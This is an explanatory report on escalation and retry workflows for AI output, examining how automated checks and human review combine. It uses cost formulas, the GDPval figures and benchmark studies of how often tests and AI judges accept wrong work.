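# Escalation and Retry Workflows for AI Output: How Human Review and Automated Checking Combine, and What They Cost

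## The parts of an AI workflow with checks

An escalation and retry workflow is a procedure for using AI output when some of it will be wrong. An AI system does a task, and a test or a person checks the result. The organisation then follows a rule to use the result, have the AI try again, or hand the task to a person. Software companies use these workflows for code changes, and insurers use them for claims.

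The AI's part of the work is usually quick and cheap, but the checking may not be. *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), a study of people who use language models over long periods, states that the tool saves a single user time only where prompting, verifying and repairing together take less time than the work they replace. The same condition applies to an organisation across thousands of tasks, and whether the organisation meets it depends on how it combines checks, retries and people.

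### A code change from request to use

The payments company Stripe runs coding agents that it calls minions. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading the results. In *Minions*, a two-part account, Stripe engineer Alistair Gray follows a code change from request to review. An engineer tags the agent in a chat thread. The agent starts up on an isolated machine, reads the thread and any linked documents, and writes the change.

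That finished change is an attempt, meaning one complete AI output for a task, before any decision to accept it. A task can take several attempts, so tasks and attempts need separate records. In the scheme described in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026), an agent's own report of success only makes an attempt ready for checking, and the task counts as complete based on evidence from outside the agent.

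Automated checks come next, and they accept or reject an attempt without a human. A check can be a test, a proof checker, a written rule or a second AI model acting as judge. Stripe runs its fastest checks first. Its linters, which flag style faults and simple mistakes, take less than five seconds. The change then goes to the company's test servers, which select the relevant tests from more than three million.

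When a failing test has an automatic fix, the system applies it. Other failures go back to the agent, which gets one more try. This retry is a repair because the agent works from the feedback; a retry can also start from scratch. If the second test run fails too, the branch goes back to the engineer who asked for it. The second part of Stripe's *Minions* explains that the process stops there because test runs use computing, time and tokens (the units of text in which model providers bill), and because Stripe expects diminishing returns from further rounds, though it publishes no figures for them.

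Handing the branch back to the engineer is an escalation, which means passing a task or an output to a human, or to a more capable and more expensive model, to make a decision or finish the work. The engineer may be able to fix the branch, and Gray writes that an imperfect run is often still a good starting point. A redo is when the engineer has to do the task themselves.

The cost of each outcome depends mostly on the cost of one AI attempt (M), one human review (R), and having a human do the task (H). A change that passes the first time takes one attempt, one test run and the attention of two people, since the requesting engineer looks it over before asking a colleague to review it. A change that fails twice takes two attempts and two test runs, plus whatever part of H is needed for the engineer to finish the work. A change that passes every test but proves unusable in review is worse,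 because the company has paid M and R and must still pay H.

An escaped error is a wrong change that passes every check and goes into use. It adds no immediate cost, but it causes a loss (L) later, partly through rework, the human labour of finding the fault and undoing it. Stripe's code handles more than a trillion dollars of payments a year, and people still review every change. InfoQ (2026) quotes Cameron Bernhardt, an engineering manager there, confirming this in March 2026.

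Each week, Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes written entirely by minions. It does not publish how many attempts failed, how many changes reviewers rejected or how long the reviews took. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the cost per accepted result, which is the total spending on attempts, checks, review and rework divided by the number of accepted results.

Retrying makes sense when the AI's output is wrong, but not when the case itself breaks a rule. Singh and Bhowmick built a prototype for underwriting commercial insurance, which means deciding whether to insure a business and at what price (*Governing the Edge*, 2026). One test application came from a courier firm whose main driver had three major violations in three years, and a fixed rule blocks any driver with two or more. A retry wouldn't change the driving record, so the system sends the application straight to an underwriter,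 with the broken rule, the evidence and a recommendation to decline. When the rule check returns a conflict instead of a clear pass or fail, the system reruns the check once with a fuller prompt and then escalates. The system took 197.5 seconds on the courier application, compared with 35 to 45 minutes by hand, but its time doesn't include what an underwriter would then spend on the file.

Jarmak wants every escalation to name the person who owns the decision, the evidence, the verdicts that person can give, what work is paused, and what event restarts it. Without these details, an escalation can go unread or get passed between teams while the work is on hold.

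### The two errors of a check

A check can be wrong in two directions. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 attempts, of which 700 are good enough to use. Its success rate (w) is then 70%. An invented but plausible check might sort them like this:

| | Check accepts | Check rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good attempts | 665 | 35 | 700 |
| Wrong attempts | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 725 | 275 | 1,000 |

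The false acceptance rate (a) is the share of wrong attempts that the check accepts, here 60 of 300, or 20%. The false rejection rate (f) is the share of good attempts that it rejects, here 35 of 700, or 5%. Someone who uses the accepted results sees a different error rate, 60 wrong out of 725, or about 8%. This rate depends on how often the AI is right as well as on the check. If only 300 of the 1,000 attempts had been good, the same check would have accepted 285 good ones and 140 wrong ones, so about a third of the accepted results would have been wrong.

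False rejections trigger unnecessary retries and fill the reviewers' queue with sound work. Jarmak calculates that at a false-alarm rate of 1%, a million harmless actions produce 10,000 cases for people to review.

A system can easily avoid approving bad applications if it also stops good ones. Singh and Bhowmick compared their prototype with two simpler systems on 20 synthetic applications. A pipeline that checked the rules only at the end stopped all six applications that broke a hard rule, but it also failed to approve any of the four straightforward ones. A single prompt to a strong model approved all four but missed one of the six, quoting the courier firm a premium of $5,200. The prototype handled all ten correctly, but it did worse than the single prompt on cases that called for judgement, so it scored 70% over the full set against the single prompt's 75%. A sample of 20 is too small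 to rank the systems.

Both rates can be measured only if somebody knows which attempts were good. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, use the verdict of the organisation's own experts as the standard and treat the AI judge's score as a rough indicator of it. For example, an answer about a financial report can use the wrong reporting year and still pass the judge. Some checks also need a "cannot tell" result. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) outlines a still untested loop in which a claim that the system can neither confirm nor refute may keep a visible "unverified" label.

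How much to trust a check depends first on what kind it is. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) ranks five kinds: exact tests with a fixed right answer; rules about form or policy; real-world results, such as a deployment or a customer's response, which are slow to arrive; an AI judge scoring against a rubric; and a human checkpoint. Among 50 publicly shared loops for coding agents, 70% relied mainly on exact tests or rules, 22% on an AI judge, and only one loop on a person. Macedo also says every loop should end in a named state, such as success, blocked or exhausted, so that running out of budget is never mistaken for success.

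### Checking, choosing, repairing and approving

Checking an output produces a verdict without changing the output. Most workflows include three other operations alongside checking.

Choosing means running several attempts and keeping the best. It always produces a winner, even when every candidate is wrong, so the winner still needs a check. Repairing means sending one output back with feedback. *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) to convert images of queuing networks* (2026), on turning diagrams into simulation models, treats the two as separate patterns: a set of parallel runs followed by a selection, and a loop in which an evaluator criticises and a generator revises. A repair may break something else, so Jarmak ties each verdict to one exact version and gives the corrected version a new identity and its own check.

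Approval happens before an action is taken. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) defines human checkpoints as points where execution pauses until a person gives permission, clarification or other input. In one of its scenarios, a purchasing agent reorders stock without approval, but a multi-year exclusive contract waits for the procurement director, who can approve, reject or modify it. The director has to review the contract before it is signed, because a later review could only record a mistake.

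The reviewer may also fail to answer. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, describe a publishing workflow that publishes approved content, sends rejected content to a separate handling step, and sends requests that time out to a manager. The approval step must also be able to block the action. Jarmak built a human approval queue and later found, in an audit, that some scripts kept running when a component was missing.

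Stripe doesn't require its agents to get approval for individual actions. The agents work on machines isolated from production systems and real user data, so Stripe gives them full permissions there and has people review the finished change instead.

### Common designs

In the simplest design, a person reviews everything. The insurer Allianz uses this design in Australia for claims over food that spoiled in a power cut. According to Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue*, seven AI agents check the cover, the weather and signs of fraud, work out a payout and write a summary in under five minutes. A claims professional then makes every payment decision. Settlement time has fallen from several days to a day or less, and much of the remaining time is presumably spent waiting for that professional.

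Roy and Singh (2026), in *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, add a critic to this design. One model looks for faults in the draft decision, the drafting model revises it once, and a person must approve it before anything binds the insurer. The critic may improve what the person reads, but the person still has to read all of it.

Stripe runs automated checks first and has people review what passes. Reviewers spend little time on code that fails its tests, but their workload still grows with every change that passes. Output is therefore limited by review capacity, the hours that qualified people have for review in a given period. Stripe counts developer attention among its scarcest resources.

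In the opposite arrangement, people see only what the check flags. In Allianz's German pet insurance, software reads the invoice, AI models compare it with the policy, and uncertain cases go to staff. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* reports that 49.7% of claims were processed fully automatically in 2025, but it gives no error rate. Cho and Sun analyse a design of this type, in which the workflow releases the first answer that scores above a threshold and hands the task to an expert if none does within a set number of rounds. They prove that a lower threshold or more rounds never reduces the share of tasks the AI handles, but the error rate among released answers can rise or fall. On questions about financial reports, a rule they calibrated against expert verdicts released about 24% of answers, with an error rate near 1.2%, and left the rest to experts.

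The same mistake by a check has different consequences in each arrangement. If people review what passes, a false acceptance takes up a reviewer's time, but the reviewer may catch it. If people see only what the check flags, a false acceptance becomes an escaped error because nobody looks at it again, while a false rejection takes some of an expert's time. So a check that is good enough for Stripe's design could be dangerous in the pet-insurance one.

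A cascade starts with a cheap model and escalates work to a stronger one, then to a person. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026) covers the lower levels: a screening step either releases an output or passes it to a language-model reviewer, which can send it back for revision. Jarmak recommends a similar order for the checks themselves, with exact rules for exact violations, AI judges for questions of context and a named human for the final verdict, but concedes that this order rests on one practitioner's account and that nobody has measured it. Cascades save money when most tasks finish at the lower levels, because a hard task adds the cost of every level it goes through.

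There is little evidence on how often people choose each design. Tang and colleagues examined 6,003 public templates for n8n, a tool for automating office work. In 2.78% of them, a person had to approve the model's output before it could trigger an outside action, such as sending an email. In 26.52%, the output could trigger the action with nothing in between. Only 684 templates had error handling that the researchers could link to the model's output. Many public templates are demonstrations, and firms keep their own workflows private, so these figures may be a poor guide to what companies run.

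### Inspection and rework before AI

Factories had most of these parts a century ago. In the 1920s, Harold Dodge and Harry Romig at Bell Telephone Laboratories worked out how an inspector could judge a batch of components from a sample. If the sample had too many defects, the inspector checked the entire batch and replaced or repaired the bad pieces. Quality engineers still call the risk of accepting a bad batch the consumer's risk, and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. The economics of retrying have changed since then, because a rejected AI attempt may waste a few minutes of computing, while a scrapped casting wasted metal and machine time.

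Radiologists adopted second readings because individual readers were unreliable. Studies of chest X-rays in the late 1940s found that experienced readers disagreed with each other and with their own earlier readings of the same film. Many European breast-screening programmes now have two radiologists read each mammogram and send disagreements to a third reader or a panel. The programmes pay for two readings of every case to find the few that need more attention.

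The closest precedent for these workflows is the post-editing of machine translation, in which a translator corrects a machine's draft. In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which advised the US government, reported that post-editing in an early trial at Georgetown University had taken slightly longer than ordinary human translation and had cost more. The drafts were too poor to be worth correcting. Machine drafts improved over the following decades, and in 2017 the International Organization for Standardization published a standard for post-editing as a professional service.

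## What an accepted result costs, and when trying the AI first pays

Any workflow that tries the AI first needs a comparison like the one in the Georgetown translation trial, including the time lost on failed attempts. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) makes such a comparison for professional tasks. Its benchmark has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience drew the tasks from their own work, and other professionals then compared unlabeled outputs from a model and a human expert.

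The cost analysis covers 220 of those tasks. On average an expert needs 404 minutes to do one (H), and reviewing a model's output takes 109 minutes (R). GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, took about 4.5 minutes per attempt (M).

### The formula

An expert asks the AI for an attempt, reviews it, and uses it if it is good enough. Otherwise the expert asks for another, and does the task by hand if n attempts fail. Suppose that every attempt has the same success rate w and that the expert always judges attempts correctly.

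The first attempt and its review always cost M + R. A second attempt happens only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − w, and a third only if both fail, which has probability (1 − w)². The expected spending on attempts and reviews is therefore

(M + R) × [1 + (1 − w) + … + (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹] = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w

All n attempts fail with probability (1 − w)ⁿ, and the expert must then spend H. Adding this gives

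**expected cost = (M + R) × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ] / w + (1 − w)ⁿ × H**

Every task ends with exactly one accepted result, so this is also the cost per accepted result. It can be measured in minutes or dollars. With a single try, it is M + R + (1 − w)H. With unlimited tries, the redo term disappears and the cost is (M + R)/w, because the expert needs 1/w attempts on average and each adds M + R.

### The break-even success rate

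One try costs M + R and has a probability w of saving the expert H. It pays if wH is greater than M + R, or

w > (M + R) / H

After a failed attempt, the time spent can't be recovered and the whole task remains to be done. Another try costs M + R and has probability w of saving H, so it is worth making if M + R < wH, the same condition as for the first try. The nth try changes the expected cost by (1 − w)ⁿ⁻¹ × (M + R − wH), and only the second factor can change sign. If w is constant, an expert should therefore either never ask the AI or keep asking until it succeeds. In practice, the tasks left after several failures tend to be the hard ones, which is one reason to stop earlier.

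In the example, the break-even win rate is (4.5 + 109)/404, or about 28%. GPT-5 exceeds it, with output that matched or beat the expert's 39% of the time. One try cuts the expected time from 404 minutes to 360, a speed-up of 1.12. A second try saves another 27 minutes and a third another 16. With unlimited tries, the expected time falls to 291 minutes, a speed-up of 1.39. GPT-4o, an older model, has a win rate of 12.5%, well below break-even. One try with it raises the expected time to 464 minutes, and an expert who kept trying until it succeeded would need 882, more than twice as long as doing the task alone.

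Patwardhan and colleagues set these figures beside a "naive" speed-up, which is just the expert's time divided by the model's.

| Model | Win rate | Naive speed-up | One try, then redo | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

The naive column ranks the four models in exactly the wrong order. It puts GPT-4o first because GPT-4o answers fastest, even though it is the only model that wastes the expert's time.

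The results in money are slightly better. At median wages for each occupation, the expert's work costs $361 per task and the review $86, while GPT-5's attempt costs less than a dollar. Trying GPT-5 first therefore breaks even when 24% of its attempts are accepted. It makes the work 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with unlimited tries.

### The ceiling set by review time

If the model never failed, the expert would still review every output, so the speed-up would be H/(M + R), or 404/113.5, which is about 3.6. Review takes 109 of those 113.5 minutes, so even an instant model would raise the speed-up only to 3.7, the most that any improvement in the AI could achieve in this workflow.

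With unlimited tries, the speed-up is this ceiling multiplied by the success rate, w. Doubling the success rate therefore helps as much as halving the time for an attempt and its review. But the success rate cannot exceed 100%, while review time is not near any such limit. When GPT-5 succeeded 39% of the time, better models could still increase the speed-up by a factor of up to 2.6, and the best models have since achieved most of that gain.

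### Newer models

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (December 2025) gave that model's rate on GDPval as 70.9%, counting ties with the human expert as successes. It gave GPT-5's rate as 38.8% with ties and 35.5% without, so the 39% in the original analysis appears to include ties, even though that analysis defines w as the share of outputs rated better than the expert's. Counting ties seems right here, since an output as good as an expert's is presumably good enough to use. But excluding them lowers GPT-5.2's rate considerably, to 49.8%.

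By April 2026, OpenAI was reporting 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table below applies the formula to these rates, with H and R unchanged. It uses two values for M because newer models may take longer. OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as more than 11 times as fast as the experts, which would mean up to about 37 minutes per attempt.

| Model | Success rate | One try (M = 4.5) | Unlimited tries (M = 4.5) | One try (M = 37) | Unlimited tries (M = 37) |
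|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 1.64 | 2.40 | 1.45 | 1.86 |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 1.75 | 2.52 | 1.53 | 1.96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 2.09 | 2.86 | 1.79 | 2.22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 2.32 | 3.02 | 1.95 | 2.35 |
| Perfect model | 100% | 3.56 | 3.56 | 2.77 | 2.77 |

All of them are well above the break-even point, even at M = 37, where it rises to 36%. Moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 raises the speed-up with one try from 1.12 to 2.32, but a better model would add little more. With unlimited tries and M = 4.5, replacing GPT-5.5 with a perfect model would raise the speed-up from 3.02 to 3.56, while halving the review time would raise it to 5.8, provided the reviewers still caught the same errors. With only one try, the two improvements are worth about the same, since a perfect model would also remove the 15% chance of a full redo.

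Longer run times may matter more in future. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a simulation in which the new model took about 40 minutes per task on a test of computer use, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, took about 75. If a GDPval attempt took 75 minutes, break-even would be 46% and the ceiling would be 2.2. But an expert who has other work to do during the run loses little of that time. A firm that counts only its labour and computing costs can nearly ignore M, because OpenAI put GPT-5.2's cost at under 1% of the expert's.

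More recent models are hard to add to the table. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports results on GDPval-AA v2, a version adapted by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in Elo points, a chess-style rating that ranks models against each other. The launch tables for GPT-6 Astra have no GDPval figure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found Astra about 45 points below GPT-5.6 Sol, while using 24 turns per task instead of 45. On the usual Elo scale, Astra's output would win about 44% of comparisons with Sol's, but the formula needs a win rate against a human expert.

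### Whether a win means a usable result

The formula needs the share of outputs that are good enough to use, but GDPval measures how often an output matches or beats an expert's. That standard is too strict in one respect, because a weaker output can still do the job. Patwardhan and colleagues had further graders review a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs. The graders rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic and nearly half acceptable but weaker than the human version. For 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred the model's work. If all outputs except the bad or catastrophic ones count as usable, GPT-5's success rate rises from 39% to about 82%, and its speed-up with one try rises from 1.12 to 2.18.

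So loosening the standard for "good enough" improves GPT-5's result almost as much as moving to GPT-5.5 does under the strict standard. The 82% is probably too high, because the second round covered only the losses, and reviewing the wins again would presumably have overturned some of those too.

Other features of the benchmark also make the models look better than they are. An output can win because the human version was poor. The prompts contain everything the model needs to know, which a request from a colleague rarely does, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their length. Even good outputs may need work. OpenAI quotes a judge who praised one especially strong GPT-5.2 result but added that it still had minor errors to correct.

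Evidence from real work is less encouraging than the 2026 win rates. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met its standard for an employee. A model can miss that standard and still produce many usable outputs, so this doesn't give a value for w, but managers should be wary of assuming 85%. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026) offers a further hint by comparing gains on GDPval with growth in use across departments. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.34 over 19 departments, so benchmark gains leave most of the variation in that growth unexplained.

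The success rate also depends heavily on the kind of work. On Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*, five leading agents score between 66% and 76% on long tasks in investment banking, corporate law and consulting. If those scores were success rates and H and R stayed the same, one try would give a speed-up of 1.6 to 1.9. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tests models on specialist fields such as chip design and quantitative trading, where the best model scores only 12%. At a 12% success rate, trying the AI first saves time only if an attempt and its review together take less than 12% of the time the expert would need to do the task, or about 48 minutes for a 404-minute task.

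### Why averages mislead

Patwardhan and colleagues put the average w, R and H into the formula, but the tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours. Using averages makes the models look better than they are, because they win less often on the longer tasks, which also take longer to redo.

Suppose half of a firm's tasks take an expert 100 minutes and the AI succeeds on 60% of them, while the other half take 708 minutes and it succeeds on 20%. The averages are 404 minutes and 40%, close to the figures for GPT-5. Using these averages, the formula gives an expected time of 356 minutes with one try, including 242 minutes for experts to redo failed tasks. But the AI fails more often on the longer tasks, so the average redo time is 303 minutes (half of 0.4 × 100 plus half of 0.8 × 708). That raises the expected time to 417 minutes, which is longer than the 404 minutes experts would average without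 the AI.

The firm could use the AI for only some of its tasks, but to choose them it needs w, R and H for each type of task. A short task isn't necessarily a good candidate. If reviewing the output of a 100-minute task took 109 minutes, even a perfect model would slow the expert down.

### Review time, reuse and the review of human work

The 109 minutes come from benchmark graders who ranked two or more outputs, one of them by a human, and wrote detailed reasons for their choices. Someone checking a single draft might need much less time. The researchers also used the time from each grader's first encounter with a task, and they note that reviewers get faster with familiarity. But the graders had nothing at stake, and a lawyer or accountant who has to sign the work may read it more slowly. If review took half as long, break-even would fall to about 15% and GPT-5's speed-up with unlimited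 tries would rise from 1.39 to 2.7, though GPT-4o would still fall just short of breaking even.

The treatment of failed drafts matters about as much. In the formula a rejected draft is worthless and the expert starts again from nothing, whereas Stripe's engineers often find an imperfect run a good starting point. Let s be the share of the expert's work that a failed draft saves. The expected time with one try becomes

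M + R + (1 − w)(1 − s)H

If s is 20%, GPT-4o's speed-up rises from 0.87, a clear loss of time, to 1.03, a small saving. GPT-5's rises from 1.12 to 1.30. If failed drafts saved more than 28% of the work, trying the AI first would save time even if no draft were usable as is. s can also be negative, for example when a draft with a plausible but wrong structure misleads the expert and adds work. GDPval doesn't measure s.

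Many firms already have a second person check professional work, and Patwardhan and colleagues leave out the time this takes. If checking a colleague's work also took 109 minutes, the human route would take 513 minutes, not 404. Break-even would then fall to 22%, GPT-5's speed-up with one try would rise to 1.20, and the ceiling to 4.5. They also note that an expert who adjusts the prompt after a failure will probably do better on the next try. Most of these omissions make the AI look worse than it would be in practice, but the assumption that the reviewer never misses an error makes it look better.

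### When errors get through

Let a be the reviewer's false acceptance rate and L the average loss from each escaped error. With one try, the expected cost becomes

M + R + (1 − w) × [(1 − a)H + aL]

A missed error saves the cost of a redo immediately but costs L later, so careless review will look like an improvement to a firm that records only working time. If GPT-5's reviewers missed one wrong attempt in five, its apparent speed-up with unlimited tries would rise from 1.39 to 1.82. The reviewers would accept a result sooner, but about 24% of the accepted results would be wrong.

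If H is $361 and an attempt with its review costs $90, GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9% brings the expected cost per task down to about $145, provided the reviewer catches every error. If the reviewer instead misses one wrong attempt in five, a figure chosen only for illustration, an error escapes in about 3% of tasks. The cost before losses from those errors is then $134, which saves $227 per task, but an average loss of about $7,500 per escaped error would cancel that saving.

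Solving for w gives the success rate at which trying the AI first pays:

w > 1 − (H − M − R) / [(1 − a)H + aL]

| Average loss from an escaped error | Break-even success rate |
|---|---|
| $361 (the same as a redo) | 25% |
| $1,000 | 45% |
| $10,000 | 88% |
| $100,000 | 99% |

The models of 2025 were already good enough for work whose errors are cheap to fix. When an average error costs $10,000, GPT-5.5 is not good enough despite its high win rate, and the firm needs a more careful reviewer or a better model.

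Most errors cost far less than the worst ones. Graders rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing outputs catastrophic, which included wrong diagnoses and advice that would cause physical harm. For GPT-5.5's missed failures to cost $7,500 on average, a catastrophic one would have to cost about $250,000. This assumes that the same share of its failures is catastrophic, that reviewers miss all kinds equally often, and that only the catastrophic ones do damage. A $250,000 loss is plausible in medicine or structural engineering but unlikely for a sales presentation.

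The naive speed-up also leaves out the cost of catastrophic failures. GPT-5 lost 61% of its comparisons, and the same 3% of those losses were catastrophic, or about 1.8% of all its outputs. A firm that used every output unread would save about $360 per task, but catastrophes costing $20,000 on average would cancel that saving, even if every other failure cost nothing.

A reviewer can check every statement in an AI's answer and still miss an expensive omission. In one task from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests AI agents on tax work, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 asks whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, but it didn't mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. At a 15% tax rate, that could cost her $37,500.

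People make such mistakes too, so a fair comparison subtracts the losses from their errors. If experts working alone let a costly error through in 1% of tasks, trying GPT-5.5 first saves money until the average loss per error reaches about $10,600, up from $7,500. If they did so in 3.5% of tasks, the AI route would let through fewer errors than the experts, and larger losses would favour it.

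## Automated checks and the errors they let through

In the cost formulas so far, an expert reads every attempt. An automated check can reject some bad attempts first, and because review is the slow step, even a mediocre check saves time. Suppose a check accepts 30% of GPT-5's wrong attempts at the 404-minute task (a = 0.3) and rejects 10% of the good ones (f = 0.1), and the expert reads only the attempts it accepts. The check passes 53% of attempts, so average review time per task falls from 109 minutes to 58. The expert must also redo the tasks where the check rejected a good attempt, which adds an average of 16 minutes per task. The expected time with one try falls from 360 minutes to 325, not counting the check itself.

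The firm would save more by using the accepted outputs unread, provided that few enough of them were wrong.

### The share of accepted outputs that are wrong

A share w of attempts is good, and the check accepts 1 − f of those. The remaining 1 − w are wrong, and the check accepts a of those. Among accepted outputs, therefore,

**share wrong = (1 − w)a / [(1 − w)a + w(1 − f)]**

GPT-5's success rate was 39%, so wrong outputs that pass the check make up 0.61 × 0.3 = 18.3% of all attempts, and good outputs that pass make up 0.39 × 0.9 = 35.1%. About 34% of accepted outputs are therefore wrong. That is much better than the 61% without a check, but few firms could use such results without reading them first. With GPT-5.5's success rate of 84.9%, the same check would leave just under 6% of accepted outputs wrong.

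The formula is simpler in odds, since a check multiplies the odds that an output is good by (1 − f)/a, which is 3 in this example. Halving f raises the multiplier only to about 3.2, while halving a doubles it to 6 and cuts the share of accepted outputs that are wrong to 21%. To reach 5% with GPT-5, the firm would need a check that accepts only about 3% of wrong attempts. The quality of what the firm uses therefore depends much more on false acceptances than on false rejections, which mostly add to its costs.

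### What each kind of check can miss

Barring a bug, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. But somebody has to turn the real requirement into the formal statement to be proved, and can get it wrong. If the statement says only that a sorting program returns a list in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The statement must also say that the output contains the same items as the input. Lean's conventions can also mislead, because 3 − 5 equals 0 in its natural numbers. A person therefore still has to read the statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Proof checking can't be used for most office work, because there is no formal statement to prove.

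Rule and format checks can precisely test narrow features, such as whether a form has every field or an invoice adds up, but an invoice that adds up can still bill the wrong client. Patwardhan and colleagues found limited gains from fixing format when they prompted GPT-5 to check its own files, partly by rendering them as images. This eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors also fell from 86% to 64%, but the model's win rate against human experts rose by only 5 percentage points.

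A software test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with expected ones, so it gives no direct evidence about other inputs. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Django, a tool for building websites. The task was to change how Django passes a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The original test used only the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five AI-written patches passed even though they left out the conversion to text and would fail if the password were a number.

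An AI judge can assess things that are hard to write a test for, such as whether a memo answers the client's question, but it may accept a persuasive mistake. It also needs the right evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), judges without the source document had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of good outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected) of at most 0.587, while judges with the document scored at least 0.775. Guessing gives 0.5. In a related test, a Gemini judge with the source outscored a Claude Opus judge without it, so a firm may gain more by giving its judge the files than by paying for a better model.

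### How often tests accept bad code

Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. They ran these tests on 11,041 patches from the 30 top-ranked agents. All the patches had passed the original tests, but the new tests rejected 2,184, or 19.8%. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

That drop gives a rough false acceptance rate for the original tests. If the new tests are right and the original tests rejected no good patches, 37.8% of the leading agent's patches were wrong. The original tests accepted 16.6 of those 37.8 percentage points, or about 44% of the wrong patches. Because the agent usually got the task right, only about a fifth of its accepted patches were wrong.

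Stronger tests can also be too strict. Before the final evaluation, Yu's team found 53 tasks with new tests that required incidental behaviour of the reference solution, and revised or removed those tests (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026, *Patch correctness in automated program repair*). In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark, are broken. Some have tests that require details missing from the prompt, and others have tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

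Coding agents often write their own tests, so an agent that misreads a request may build the same mistake into both the code and the tests. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment on 449 tasks in which patches that had passed AI-written tests were run against the benchmark's hidden tests. Of the patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50 of 229 (22%) failed the hidden tests, as did 58 of 176 (33%) from GPT-4o. In another study they cover, researchers filtered patches with AI-written tests, which rejected 80% of the good patches and left a set in which slightly more than half were bad.

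Code can also pass good tests and still be unfit to use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. METR's *Research Update* (2025) reports that the model's code passed the project's tests 38% of the time. METR's staff examined 15 attempts and judged that none could go into the project as it stood. In 12 of them the core function was missing or wrong. Nearly all lacked adequate tests, and poor documentation and untidy code were common. Four of the 15 had passed the project's tests, and METR estimated that those needed 26 minutes of repair on average. The tasks had taken people 1.3 hours on average, so a draft that passed the tests saved about two thirds of the time, not counting review.

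METR (2026) followed this with a larger comparison. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models released in 2024 and 2025, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. Roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. That estimate is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the projects had merged. Some rejections were about style, but others were for code that didn't fix the problem or broke something else.

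Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to comments, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of these faults. The tests rarely rejected valid patches. When maintainers reviewed patches that the tests had rejected for 27 issues, they found a valid one for only one issue.

A check can get closer to a maintainer's standard if maintainers help build it, as they did for FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes coding agents. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes grading that combines hidden tests with a maintainer's rubric for behaviour, style and project conventions. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* reports a false positive rate 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's. But the developers spent more than 40 hours on each task, and a firm could justify that much work only for a check it would use many times.

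### How often AI judges accept wrong answers

To measure a judge's errors, researchers need tasks whose answers they know and can hide from the judge. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) used school and competition mathematics problems. Small Qwen2.5 models attempted the problems, and an OpenAI model judged each solution without seeing the correct answer.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the false acceptance rate rose from 0.12 for answers from the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 0.55 for answers from one with 14 billion. The larger models' mistakes were more convincing. Larger models also make fewer mistakes, so their accepted answers aren't necessarily worse. But if model accuracy and the share of correct answers accepted stayed the same, this rise would divide the odds that an accepted answer is right by about 4.6. To keep the share of wrong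 answers among those accepted from rising, a model that had been right 30% of the time would have to be right 66% of the time.

Stronger judges caught far more wrong answers. On hard competition problems, GPT-4o mini accepted 42% of the wrong answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini accepted 5% to 9%. But GPT-4.1 also rejected some correct answers, since it rejected 46% of all answers and only 39% were wrong. If it accepted 5% of the wrong answers, it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

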